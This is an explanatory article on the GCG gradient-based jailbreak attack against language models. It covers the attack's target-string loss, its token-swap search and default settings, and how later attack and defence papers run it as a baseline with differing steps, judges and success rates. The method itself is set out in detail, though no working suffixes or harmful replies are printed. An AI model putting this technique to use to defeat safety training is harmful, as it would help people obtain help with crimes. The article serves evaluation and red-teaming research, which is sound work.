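# Default-setting GCG as the baseline in jailbreak attack papers

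## What is the GCG attack, and what are its default settings?

Companies train the language models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, setting up scenarios that misled the model. Attempts to automate this work had mostly failed before Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the greedy coordinate gradient attack, or GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a string of tokens (the word pieces and punctuation marks that a language model reads and writes) that makes the model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The strings it finds mostly look like gibberish.

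Researchers who propose a new attack usually compare it with GCG and report how much more often their own method succeeds. This margin depends on how they ran GCG as well as on the new method. Most use the default settings from the 2023 paper: 500 steps, a 20-token string, 512 candidates per step, and a shortlist of 256 replacement tokens for each position. To judge the margin, readers need to know what these settings control and how they became standard.

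### What the attack optimizes

GCG requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Researchers therefore run it on models with published weights. The 2023 experiments mainly used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from Meta, resists attack much better than Vicuna-7B.

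A chat model receives a user's message together with the developer's system prompt and markers that show whose turn it is. The attacker controls only the message. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, a fixed number of tokens that the attack changes. Putting these tokens at the end of the message is a convention. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats their position as a separate setting and considers putting them before the request.

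The search minimizes a loss that depends only on the beginning of the model's answer. For each request, Zou and colleagues write a target string that agrees to the request and repeats it ("Sure, here is how to ..."), on the theory that a model that has started to agree will probably go on to comply. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and others may be more likely under the model than the chosen one. Targeting only the first word, "Sure", could fail because a suffix might produce it by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

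The quantity that GCG minimizes is the token-forcing loss, the negative log-probability of the target string:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is everything the model reads (wrapping, request and suffix), and $x^{\star}$ is the target string, which has $H$ tokens. The attacker wants a low loss, which would be zero if the model were certain to write the target.

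A suffix with a lower loss is not always better at jailbreaking the model. Suppose the target has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives every target token a probability of 0.7, and the loss is 3.57. With suffix B, the first token has a probability of only 0.05 and the other nine have 0.99 each, and the loss is 3.09. GCG would therefore choose B. But a model that always writes its most probable next token will produce the whole target after A, while after B it will very likely open with something else, such as a refusal. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Among suffixes that had a low loss and still failed, the loss on the first token was much higher than on the later ones.

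A judge has to decide from the model's response whether the attack worked. The judge may be a rule (does the response contain a phrase typical of refusals?), a trained classifier or a person. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests on which the judge finds a success. Judges can disagree widely. *PAL* (2024), which presents an attack with the same kind of target string, includes a test on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo in which two human labellers found 37 successful jailbreaks. Only 6 of those responses repeated the target string word for word, so a judge that required an exact match would have missed the other 31.

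### One step of the search

A run usually starts from a meaningless placeholder suffix. In the 2023 attack, this was 20 exclamation marks, one per token. Each step then goes as follows.

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss for every suffix position. It represents the token at that position as a vector with a one at the current token and zeros at every other token in the vocabulary, and it treats these entries as if they could vary smoothly. One pass backwards through the model then yields an estimate, for every position and every token, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
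2. For each of the 20 positions it keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient, which are the ones that promise the largest drop in loss. This shortlist length is called top-k, and the shortlists together hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible single-token swaps.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random, picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist. Every draw gives a candidate suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
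4. It runs the model on all 512 candidates, measures the true loss of each, and keeps the best. That candidate becomes the current suffix, and the next step starts from it.

The name describes the procedure. The program changes one coordinate (position) at a time, takes the best swap it has tested, and uses gradients to choose which swaps to test. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing them all at every step would take too much computation. The shortlists keep 0.8% of the 640,000 swaps, and the random draw reduces the share to 0.08%.

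The fourth step is needed because the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly. It describes a tiny movement away from the current token, whereas a swap jumps to a different one, and Zou and colleagues call the gradients highly noisy. *ADAPT* (2026) examines the estimate more closely in a related task, searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. A large share of the candidates there were only marginally better than one would otherwise expect, though the very top-ranked ones were occasionally disproportionately good. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others that did lower the loss. These measurements may not carry over exactly to jailbreaks, but they fit GCG's design, which uses gradients only to shortlist swaps and then chooses among them by measuring the loss exactly.

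Published descriptions of GCG differ on which suffix it keeps, so two groups can both use "GCG at default settings" and run slightly different programs. In the pseudocode of the 2023 paper, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, and the attack returns the suffix from the last step. Liao and Sun describe a GCG that continues from the lowest-loss suffix found so far and returns the lowest-loss suffix of the entire process.

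In both versions, the search follows a single path. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes optimizers of this family as keeping one current suffix and using the other candidates only to choose the next swap. A run follows one such path from a starting suffix through a fixed number of steps, and a restart is another run on the same request from a different starting suffix. Because the program draws its swaps at random, even two runs from the same 20 exclamation marks will take different paths if their random seeds differ. The result of a single run is therefore partly luck.

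The procedure so far optimises the suffix for one request, which is the single-behaviour setting. In the universal setting, one suffix has to work for many requests, so the program adds up the losses and gradients over several training requests, scaling each request's gradient first so that none dominates. Zou and colleagues found that it worked better to start with one request and add the next only when the current suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones.

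### What the default configuration costs

A default run has 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so it takes 256,000 candidate evaluations and 500 gradient computations. Each candidate evaluation is one forward pass, in which the model reads the prompt, suffix and target and returns probabilities. Zou and colleagues say these forward passes account for by far the most computation. Doubling the number of steps or candidates doubles the number of forward passes. A longer suffix adds only a few tokens to each pass, and changing top-k barely changes the amount of computation.

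The actual number of evaluations is a little lower than 256,000. A candidate is a list of tokens, but an attacker who types a message submits text, which the model's tokenizer may split into different tokens. GCG therefore discards candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The original code does this after drawing its 512 candidates and does not replace the discarded ones. According to *PAL*, this removes 5–10% of them, which leaves roughly 230,000 to 243,000 evaluations per run.

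*PAL* reports that 500 steps take 2 to 4 hours per request on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor, or about 14 to 29 seconds per step. Testing 100 requests against one model would then take 200 to 400 hours of processor time. At the paper's January 2024 rental price of $1.79 an hour, that would cost about $360 to $720. Liao and Sun spent 122 hours on 100 requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ran 1,000 steps with 256 candidates each, which again makes 256,000 evaluations. Their universal suffix took 6 hours.

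These running times probably explain much of how people use the baseline. One comparison, with one model and one run per request, already takes a processor days or weeks. Sixteen runs per request would take 3,200 to 6,400 hours at *PAL*'s speed.

### Where the four numbers came from

Zou and colleagues set these values for a comparison with three older methods of automatic prompt search. AutoPrompt, from 2020, is the most similar to GCG. It also shortlists tokens by gradient and tests them exactly, but it picks one position before each step and tests swaps only there. PEZ, from 2023, adjusts the suffix as continuous vectors and projects them back onto real tokens. GBDA, from 2021, uses the Gumbel-softmax to make the choice of tokens smooth, so that ordinary gradient descent can work on it.

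All four methods optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. AutoPrompt and GCG both used a batch of 512 candidates and a top-k of 256. For PEZ and GBDA, the researchers optimized 16 randomly initialized sequences per target and kept the best one. The paper mentions no restarts for GCG or AutoPrompt in this comparison, and it reports no search over the number of tokens, the number of steps, the batch size or the top-k. These values were chosen to compare the methods in one experiment, and the paper doesn't present them as the best settings for GCG.

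The shared default settings did not put the methods on equal terms. Over 500 steps, PEZ and GBDA made 8,000 gradient computations with their 16 sequences, while GCG made 256,000 forward passes and 500 gradient computations. AutoPrompt matched GCG in the number of evaluations, but the shared top-k, read literally, put it at a disadvantage. AutoPrompt draws its candidates from a single position with 256 shortlisted tokens, so its batch of 512 can hold at most 256 different candidates. GCG draws its 512 from 5,120 possibilities, and on average about 487 of them are different. Zou and colleagues give no result for AutoPrompt with a longer shortlist, so whether one would have narrowed the gap is unknown. Later papers that use default-setting GCG as a baseline have the same problem.

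The test set, AdvBench, was also new, and many later papers reuse it. It contains 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, which the attack must make the model write exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, for which any genuine attempt to comply counts as a success. (Liao and Sun count 520 behaviours.) The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours themselves and had a language model without safety training generate the rest from samples of these.

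For the single-target experiments they took the first 100 items of each part and ran one optimization per item. In the strings test the 20 tokens made up the whole user message, and in the behaviours test they followed the request. For the universal experiments they optimized one suffix on 25 behaviours and then tried it on 100 behaviours that had played no part in the search. These were the success rates, in per cent:

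| Model | Attack | Exact strings, one at a time | Single-behaviour | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
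| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

PEZ and GBDA barely worked on either model, and the budget probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. AutoPrompt came closer to GCG, though the gap varies by test. Both succeeded on nearly every behaviour on Vicuna-7B, so results on that model barely distinguish between two good attacks. Eliciting exact strings is harder, and GCG clearly outperformed AutoPrompt at it on both models.

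On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG leads by 11 points in the single-behaviour setting, 56% against 45%. This lead is uncertain because it comes from 100 requests with one run each. If the two results are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +25 points. The lead is far larger in the universal setting, 84% against 35% on the held-out requests, but each of these figures describes one suffix from one optimization. Testing a suffix on 100 requests measures how well that suffix works, but not how much the result would differ in another run of the same method.

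In the table, GCG does better on Llama-2-7B-Chat when it has to satisfy 25 requests at once than when it optimises for one. *PAL* reasonably calls this counter-intuitive, since a suffix that works for many requests also works for each of them. I think the most likely explanation is that the single-behaviour runs failed to find suffixes that would have worked. One suffix of the default 20 tokens worked on 84 of 100 held-out requests, so such suffixes evidently exist for most AdvBench behaviours on this model, yet separate 500-step runs found them for only 56 of 100. The two sets of 100 requests are different, which weakens the argument somewhat. Still, 56% looks more like the result of one short search than the limit of what GCG can do. Later papers have reported quite different figures for the same attack on the same model, down to 20% in Liao and Sun's test on 30 requests.

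It is also not entirely clear how Zou and colleagues judged these responses. They counted a behaviour as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at it, and they add that deciding this may take human judgement. *PAL* says they checked for a set of pre-defined strings. That method is easier to run but cruder, because a response can avoid every stock refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful. The exact-strings column is the only one this uncertainty doesn't affect.

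GCG became famous largely because of a separate experiment on models whose weights the researchers did not have. They optimized suffixes on open models and tested them, with 388 new requests, on commercial chatbots of 2023. Counting a request as a success if any one of several suffixes worked, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Longer optimization sometimes made the suffixes transfer less well. These figures are now out of date, and they come from a different kind of test than the direct, white-box attack, whose default configuration later papers copy.

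### What "default" has come to mean

Some of these defaults have since changed. Gray Swan, whose founding team includes some of GCG's inventors, released *nanoGCG*, a lighter implementation, in 2024, and many researchers now start from a package like this one instead of the original code. The *nanoGCG* documentation lists the same 20 starting tokens, 512 candidates and top-k of 256, but only 250 steps, which halves the number of candidate evaluations to 128,000. The placeholder is now a row of x's instead of exclamation marks.

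Other papers use "default" for different GCG settings. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) gives 250 steps and 512 candidates as GCG's default hyperparameters. In Liao and Sun's table, the row labelled "GCG default" refers to the rule of keeping only the lowest-loss suffix, and it uses 256 candidates per step and, for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,000 steps. Readers therefore need to check the number of steps and candidates before comparing "default GCG" scores across papers.

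## How do later papers run GCG as a baseline?

Papers that use GCG as a baseline may run it with the full 256,000 candidate evaluations per request or with about a twentieth of that. Four papers from 2023 to 2026 show the range. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used GCG to test simple defences. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) made it one of seven attacks in JailTrickBench, a benchmark that runs attacks against defended and undefended models. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new attack, DJA, and compared it with GCG. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced GCG's gradient computation with a prediction that takes less compute and compared the result with ordinary GCG.

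All four groups ran GCG themselves. The table compares their settings with the 2023 settings and the defaults of the *nanoGCG* package. The last column gives steps multiplied by candidates. A dash marks a setting the researchers don't give when describing their GCG runs (for Jain and colleagues, in the main text).

| Source of the settings | Steps | Suffix tokens | Candidates per step | Top-k | Runs per request | Models attacked | Candidate evaluations per request |
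|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | 500 | 20 | 512 | 256 | 1 | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 256,000 |
| *nanoGCG* defaults | 250 | 20 | 512 | 256 | does not apply | does not apply | 128,000 |
| Jain and colleagues | 500 | 20 | 512 (implied) | — | — | Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together | 512,000 over two models |
| Xu and colleagues | 500 | 20 | 64 | 256 | — | Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32,000 |
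| Xiu and colleagues | 300 | 20 | 512 | 256 | — | Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | 153,600 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | 25 | 10 | "default", no number | 64 | — | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-2-7B | 12,800 if the default is 512 |

None of the four later groups reports how many times it ran GCG on each request. Each most likely ran it once, because a group that ran it several times would have to explain whether its score counts the best run or the average.

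The last column measures compute, but two searches that use the same amount can still differ. Liao and Sun's GCG runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat use as much compute as a default run, but they make twice as many swaps and choose each one from half as many candidates.

### Keeping the 2023 settings

Jain and colleagues stay closest to the original. They deliberately held the attacker to the budget of the 2023 paper, which they put at 513,000 model evaluations across two models. That is 513 evaluations per model per step, which fits 512 candidates plus one pass for the gradient. The total also fits a suffix made for one request at a time, since a universal suffix trained on 25 requests would need about 25 times as many evaluations.

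In computer vision, researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image. A person typing to a chatbot faces no such limit, so Jain and colleagues propose limiting the number of model evaluations instead. They estimate that GCG already takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

Even so, their runs differ from the single-behaviour attack in the 2023 results because each suffix had to work on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, another open chat model, at the same time. This difference isn't apparent from the settings "500 steps, 20 tokens" alone.

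A weak GCG run makes a new defence look better, just as it makes a new attack look better by comparison. Jain and colleagues attribute part of their defences' success to the weakness of the text optimizers available in 2023.

### Keeping the steps but cutting the candidates

Xu and colleagues say they followed most of the original settings, keeping the 500 steps, the 20 tokens and the top-k of 256. They cut the batch size from 512 to 64 because larger batches ran out of memory. In the 2023 paper the batch size is the number of candidates per step, so each of their steps most likely tested 64 swaps. A full run would then evaluate 32,000 swaps, an eighth of the default.

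Limited memory does not require testing fewer candidates. A program can test 512 candidates in eight groups of 64 and keep the best overall, which uses only as much memory as testing 64 but takes as long as testing 512. If Xu and colleagues reduced only the group size, their search matched the default and the figure in the table is too low. They mention only the smaller batch, without saying whether they also tested fewer candidates.

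Computing time may also have mattered. The roughly 354 experiments in JailTrickBench took about 55,000 hours on A800 processors, or roughly 155 hours each, and the researchers estimated the total cost at $65,000. They attacked 100 requests from the MaliciousInstruct dataset and 50 from AdvBench, using a subset because the full AdvBench set contains duplicates.

Their overview of published attack settings also mixes units. Under "attack queries" it lists 500 for GCG, 1,000 for GPTFuzz and 60 for PAIR. GPTFuzz and PAIR both use a language model to write or rewrite jailbreak prompts, and each of their queries is one prompt sent to the target model. GCG's 500 are steps, and at the 2023 settings every step tests up to 512 suffixes. GCG therefore needs about 256 times as many queries as GPTFuzz, although its listed figure is half as large.

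### Cutting the steps to 300

DJA, the new attack from Xiu and colleagues, works in rounds of up to ten optimization steps. They first ran it on 40 models with no limit on rounds, and on 36 of these it needed fewer than 30 rounds on average. They therefore gave every method in their comparison, including DJA, 30 × 10 = 300 steps, and they describe this uniform budget as a way to ensure a fair comparison.

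The new method's needs thus set the budget for all the others. On the four models in the comparison, DJA had needed between 1.9 and 8.0 rounds on average when it had no limit, so the cap hardly affected it. Three of the four baselines lost a large part of the steps that their own authors had given them, and GCG lost two fifths of its 2023 budget:

| Baseline | Steps by default | Steps in the comparison | What it had beyond plain GCG |
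|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 500 (2023 paper), 250 (*nanoGCG*) | 300 | nothing |
| I-GCG | 500 | 300 | a starting suffix already optimized on an easy request, several tokens changed per step, a modified target string |
| AdvPrefix | 1,000 | 300 | four target strings per request, chosen to suit the model, with the best result reported |
| COLD-Attack | 2,000 | 300 | a different search, which adjusts the suffix as continuous values and then converts it to tokens |

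Xiu and colleagues ran GCG for 300 steps using *nanoGCG*, which is 50 more than the package's default and 200 fewer than the default in the 2023 paper. Their list of departures from the original papers covers the other three baselines but not GCG.

Computing time does not seem to explain the cap. GCG took 16.1 hours to run on the test set with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At the same speed, the full 2023 budget of 500 steps would have taken about 27 hours, roughly 11 more.

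Xiu and colleagues argue for an attack whose budget grows with the difficulty of the request. On 30 of the 40 models, at least one request took DJA more than 30 rounds, and they warn that a fixed cap "would leave the hardest prompt unsolved on most models". The same reasoning applies to the baselines, which had to stop at 300 steps however hard the request was.

### Cutting the steps to 25

Ciosek and colleagues went much further, to 25 steps and a top-k of 64. They give no reason for either number, but their aim was probably a factor. They wanted to produce as many successful attacks per second as possible, even at a lower success rate, and a short run suits that.

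Computing time is another possible reason. Their ordinary GCG took about ten seconds per request on Llama-2-7B. Runs of 500 steps would take 20 times as long, or roughly 18 hours for 320 test requests on one model. They tested three models on two sets of requests with two versions of the attack.

The smaller settings change how GCG searches as well as how long it runs. The starting suffix has ten exclamation marks, so the shortlists hold 10 × 64 = 640 possible swaps, compared with 5,120 in the 2023 configuration. If each step draws 512 candidates, it tests about 350 different swaps, more than half of those available, while a default step tests about a tenth. The reduced version therefore relies much more on the gradient to rank good tokens near the top, and much less on chance to find them further down.

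The low settings do little harm to the comparison Ciosek and colleagues wanted to make. They asked whether a predicted gradient can stand in for an exact one, and both versions of the attack ran for the same 25 steps. The scores are a poor measure of what GCG can do on these models, and nobody should reuse them for that purpose. As a floor, the researchers also tested a random suffix with no search. On Llama-2-7B, it worked for 8.1% of the requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, while 25-step GCG worked for 17.2%.

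### Testing suffixes on a model they were not made for

For a model whose weights aren't public, researchers must either transfer GCG suffixes from an open model, as Zou and colleagues did, or leave the model's GCG score out of the table.

Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compares PAIR with GCG on JailbreakBench, a shared set of 100 harmful requests. It reports direct GCG results only for Vicuna and Llama-2, because GCG needs white-box access. PAIR only has to send prompts and read the replies, so it can attack closed models directly.

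A transferred score depends on whether the search succeeded on the first model and whether the suffix works on the second. The attack gets no feedback from the model it is scored on. If the rival method revised its prompts after each reply from that model, the margin between the two methods partly reflects that feedback.

Jain and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, with success rates of 79% and 96%, and also tried them on Falcon-7B-Instruct (70%), ChatGLM-6B (4%) and MPT-7B-Chat (12%). The suffixes did not help on Falcon, which complies with 78% of the same kind of request without any attack. A transferred success rate should therefore be compared with the model's compliance rate without a suffix, which Jain and colleagues report for several of their models.

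Authors also calculate success rates using different totals. Jain and colleagues divide successes by all test requests. In his transfer results, Robey divides only by the prompts that had already succeeded on the first model. If 80 of 100 suffixes work on the open model and 20 of those also work on the closed one, the first method gives 20% and the second gives 25%.

Copying GCG's score from an earlier paper's table takes even less compute than transferring suffixes, but none of the four groups in the table of settings did so. A copied score depends on the earlier experiment's settings, including its number of steps, requests, judge, system prompt, and chat template. It is comparable with a new result only if the new method ran under the same conditions, and the reader usually has to open the earlier paper to find out.

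### What the name "GCG" leaves open

Two groups can use the same values for all four settings and still run different attacks, because their implementations differ in ways that papers seldom list in their tables.

Papers also differ in when a run stops. According to Xu and colleagues, the original method ends a run early if the model's response contains no stock refusal phrases. This check is crude, so a run can stop at a poor suffix with steps remaining, and a stricter judge will later count it as a failure. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a longer list of refusal phrases, though runs in JailTrickBench may still occasionally have stopped on a false success. Xiu and colleagues turned off early stopping in *nanoGCG*, so every run used all 300 steps.

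Papers also differ in the target string. Ciosek and colleagues used "Sure, here is" for every request, whereas the 2023 attack used a string that repeated the request. Xiu and colleagues also list "Sure, here is" as GCG's target, though this may be shorthand for the longer version. The shorter string is probably easier to elicit, but it doesn't tie the answer to the request. Xu and colleagues, who also used MaliciousInstruct, had GPT-4 write the target strings for that dataset.

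Implementations of GCG also differ in which tokens they allow. Ciosek and colleagues left out the original code's filter, which removes candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back, and they did not restrict tokens in any other way. Their GCG could use every candidate it drew, but some of its suffixes might turn into different tokens when typed into a chat window.

The initial suffix also varies. Ciosek and colleagues describe ten exclamation marks as the placeholder from the original GCG setup, but the 2023 experiments used 20. A reader told only that the suffix was "initialized as in the original" would assume it was twice as long.

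Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name how a paper ran GCG. Ciosek and colleagues ran it for 25 steps with ten tokens, although they took their requests and judges from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which makes their scores look comparable with others on those benchmarks.

### What the other methods received

Understanding a comparison with GCG requires knowing how the researchers set up both methods. In three of these papers, they gave the competing method something they did not give GCG.

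DJA had the most help of these attacks. At the start of each round, it samples 30 responses from the model under attack, and up to 100 if none of the first 30 is harmful enough. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o scores the responses for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. The first 20 tokens of the best response become the new target string. DJA can also lengthen the suffix when progress stalls. GCG kept the same target string and a 20-token suffix throughout.

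GPT-4o also judged which attacks had succeeded, using the same five scales. Xiu and colleagues stress that they used the same judge for every method. This makes the scoring uniform, but only DJA could query that judge during the attack and optimize for its scores.

DJA also gets up to 30 judged responses per request, with a new one generated after each round, and the request counts as broken if any of them reaches the threshold. The description of the GCG runs does not include the number of judged responses per request.

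Xiu and colleagues also tuned DJA on the test data. They tried four sampling temperatures on their AdvBench test set and kept the one that reached 100%; the others reached 95% to 98%. They ran GCG at the package's settings, except that they changed the number of steps and disabled early stopping. The tuning can account for only a few points of the gap between DJA's average of 98.8% over the four models and GCG's 25.5%. The adaptive targets and repeated responses probably matter far more, though some of that advantage comes from DJA as a method. Running GCG with a better target string and 30 judged responses would have shown how much of the advantage is due to the method.

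Although the comparison was tilted against GCG in some respects, GCG used over four times as much processor time as DJA within the same 300 steps (16.1 hours versus 3.7 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct). Each GCG step tests 512 candidates, whereas a DJA step makes a single update to a continuous version of the suffix. DJA's total is lower partly because it stops as soon as it succeeds.

Ciosek and colleagues' version of GCG needed a different kind of preparation. It uses a predictor that estimates gradients from the model's internal state, and the researchers had to fit a separate predictor for each model. For HarmBench, they ran ordinary GCG for 25 steps on 80 requests outside the test set and recorded 26 suffixes per request, including the starting one. Adding seven slightly altered copies of each suffix gave them 16,640 training examples, each of which needs an exact gradient. Attacking the 320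 test requests with ordinary GCG takes 320 × 25 = 8,000 gradient computations, so preparing the predictor took about twice as many gradients as it saved on this test.

Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that preparing the predictor is worthwhile only if it is used for many attacks. In a related experiment, which altered the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing tokens, they calculate that the predictor saves as much work as its preparation took after 1,280 to 2,113 requests. The reported gain for GCG, 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second, therefore applies to someone who already has a predictor. GCG's success rate was about the same with and without the predictor, so the predictor made the attack faster but not clearly stronger.

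JailTrickBench has no new attack to promote, but it still ran GCG on less favourable terms than AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreak prompts by recombining and altering them. JailTrickBench kept all the settings from AutoDAN's own paper. AutoDAN's search starts from jailbreak prompts written by people, and its finished prompts are 274 to 543 tokens long in the overview by Xu and colleagues. GCG started from a meaningless 20-token placeholder and, on the most likely reading, tested an eighth as many candidates as usual.

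## Why do papers report such different success rates for the same baseline?

Published success rates for GCG on the same model and benchmark differ by more than 60 percentage points. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) list five for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They cite these to show that the very low scores in their own GCG runs are not unusual. They attribute the spread to randomness in the search ("likely due to its stochastic nature"), which does contribute, but the five figures also come from different experiments.

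### What the figures measure

The 88% is Zou and colleagues' universal score on the 25 requests they used to optimize the suffix. Their universal score was 84% on new requests, and their single-behaviour score was 56%. The overview of results in the 2023 paper includes the 88% without identifying it as a training-set score, which probably explains how it ended up in the list.

The 68% comes from *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and the 43% from *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Both teams optimized a separate suffix for each request. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis take the 33% from a different paper also called *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents an attack that writes a readable suffix one token at a time. Unless they say otherwise, Zhu and colleagues train one suffix on 25 requests and test it on the next 25. The 23.7% comes from *AdvPrompter*, by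 Paulus and colleagues.

| GCG on Llama-2-7B | Source | Requests per suffix | Requests scored | Judge | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Zou and colleagues | 25 | the same 25 | "reasonable attempt" to comply | 500 |
| 84% | Zou and colleagues | 25 | 100 others | same | 500 |
| 56% | Zou and colleagues | 1 | first 100 | same | 500 |
| 68% | Guo and colleagues | 1 | 50, chosen for variety | GPT-4 | up to 500 |
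| 43% | Liu and colleagues | 1 | all 520 | a GPT model | up to 1,000 |
| 33% | Zhu and colleagues | 25 (their usual set-up) | 25 others | GPT-4 | 500 |

The three single-behaviour figures range from 43% to 68%, a spread of 25 points. The universal figures differ more. If the 33% comes from Zhu and colleagues' usual set-up, the comparable figure in the 2023 paper is 84%, which is 51 points higher. Luck can affect the universal figures more, because the 84% comes from a single search, while the single-behaviour figures are averages over 50 to 520 searches. Zhu and colleagues averaged their main results, on other models, over five training runs.

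The number of steps does not explain the spread in single-behaviour results, since Liu and colleagues ran GCG for twice as many steps as Guo and colleagues and got a lower score. GCG took Liu and colleagues about 15 minutes per request on an A100 processor, and Guo and colleagues almost four hours on a V100, an older model. Faster hardware alone would hardly make a run 15 times shorter, so the set-ups probably differed in some other way. Liu and colleagues may have used faster code, tested fewer candidates or stopped runs early, but they describe their set-up only as the official settings with 1,000 iterations.

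### The judge

Guo and colleagues scored the same responses in two ways. One judge searched for stock refusal phrases and counted a response as a success if it found none. The other was GPT-4, which they asked whether the response fulfilled the request. These are the success rates, in per cent, for GCG and for their own attack:

| Model | GCG, refusal phrases | GCG, GPT-4 | COLD-Attack, refusal phrases | COLD-Attack, GPT-4 |
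|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 92 | 100 | 86 |
| Guanaco-7B | 100 | 84 | 96 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 42 | 92 | 90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90 | 68 | 92 | 66 |

The 68% in the list is the GPT-4 score. If Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had copied the refusal-phrase score from the same row, the list would show 90%.

A phrase search counts some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures. Besides accepting useless responses, it may accept one that starts to comply and then backs out in words that aren't on the list, as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis often saw Gemma-7B do. But it rejects a response that complies fully and adds a warning containing a listed phrase. Liu and colleagues' own attack therefore scored higher on Llama-2-7B with the GPT judge (65.6%) than with the phrase search (60.8%).

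The size of the error varies so much that no fixed correction would turn one kind of score into the other. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the phrase search overstated success by 10% on Vicuna-7B, 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues' two judges gave GCG success rates of 45.4% and 43.1% on Llama-2-7B, while Guo and colleagues' two judges differed by 58 points for GCG on Mistral-7B.

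A judge can be more generous to one attack than to another, so changing the judge can change which attack leads. In the Mistral-7B row, GCG leads COLD-Attack by 8 points when success is judged by refusal phrases but trails it by 48 points when GPT-4 is the judge. This reversal is partly because COLD-Attack produced eight attack prompts per request, and GPT-4 picked the one with the most harmful response and then scored it. GCG produced one suffix, so there was nothing to select from.

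Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues measured the same problem on a larger scale in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, running 10 attacks on 25 models and scoring about 5.3 million responses with two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT, which has the stricter definition of a successful jailbreak, gave lower success rates throughout, but the gap varied by attack and by model, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. At least one judge must therefore be wrong in a way that favours some attacks over others. This test did not compare either judge with human labels, so it doesn't show which one is closer to the truth.

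### Early stopping and the choice of suffix

Guo and colleagues explain why GCG scores 100% three times in the table above. Their GCG runs stopped as soon as the model's response contained no listed refusal phrase, and the phrase search then scored that same response, so a run that stopped early had almost by definition already passed.

GPT-4, however, scored only the response to the first suffix that passed the phrase search, and on Mistral-7B it rejected 29 of the 50 responses. Guo and colleagues report no GCG runs without the early stop, so their results don't show how much of the 58-point gap comes from the phrase search being too lenient and how much from GCG stopping too soon.

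Researchers also disagree about which suffix to score after a run. The 2023 pseudocode returns the last one. Liao and Sun criticise keeping only the suffix with the lowest loss, because this misses other suffixes from the same run that work. Zhu and colleagues keep the intermediate suffix that works on the most training requests. In their GCG experiments, Beyer and colleagues generate and judge a response after every step and count the request as broken if any response succeeds. They call the result a many-trial success rate, as opposed to a single-trial rate, which is based on one final suffix.

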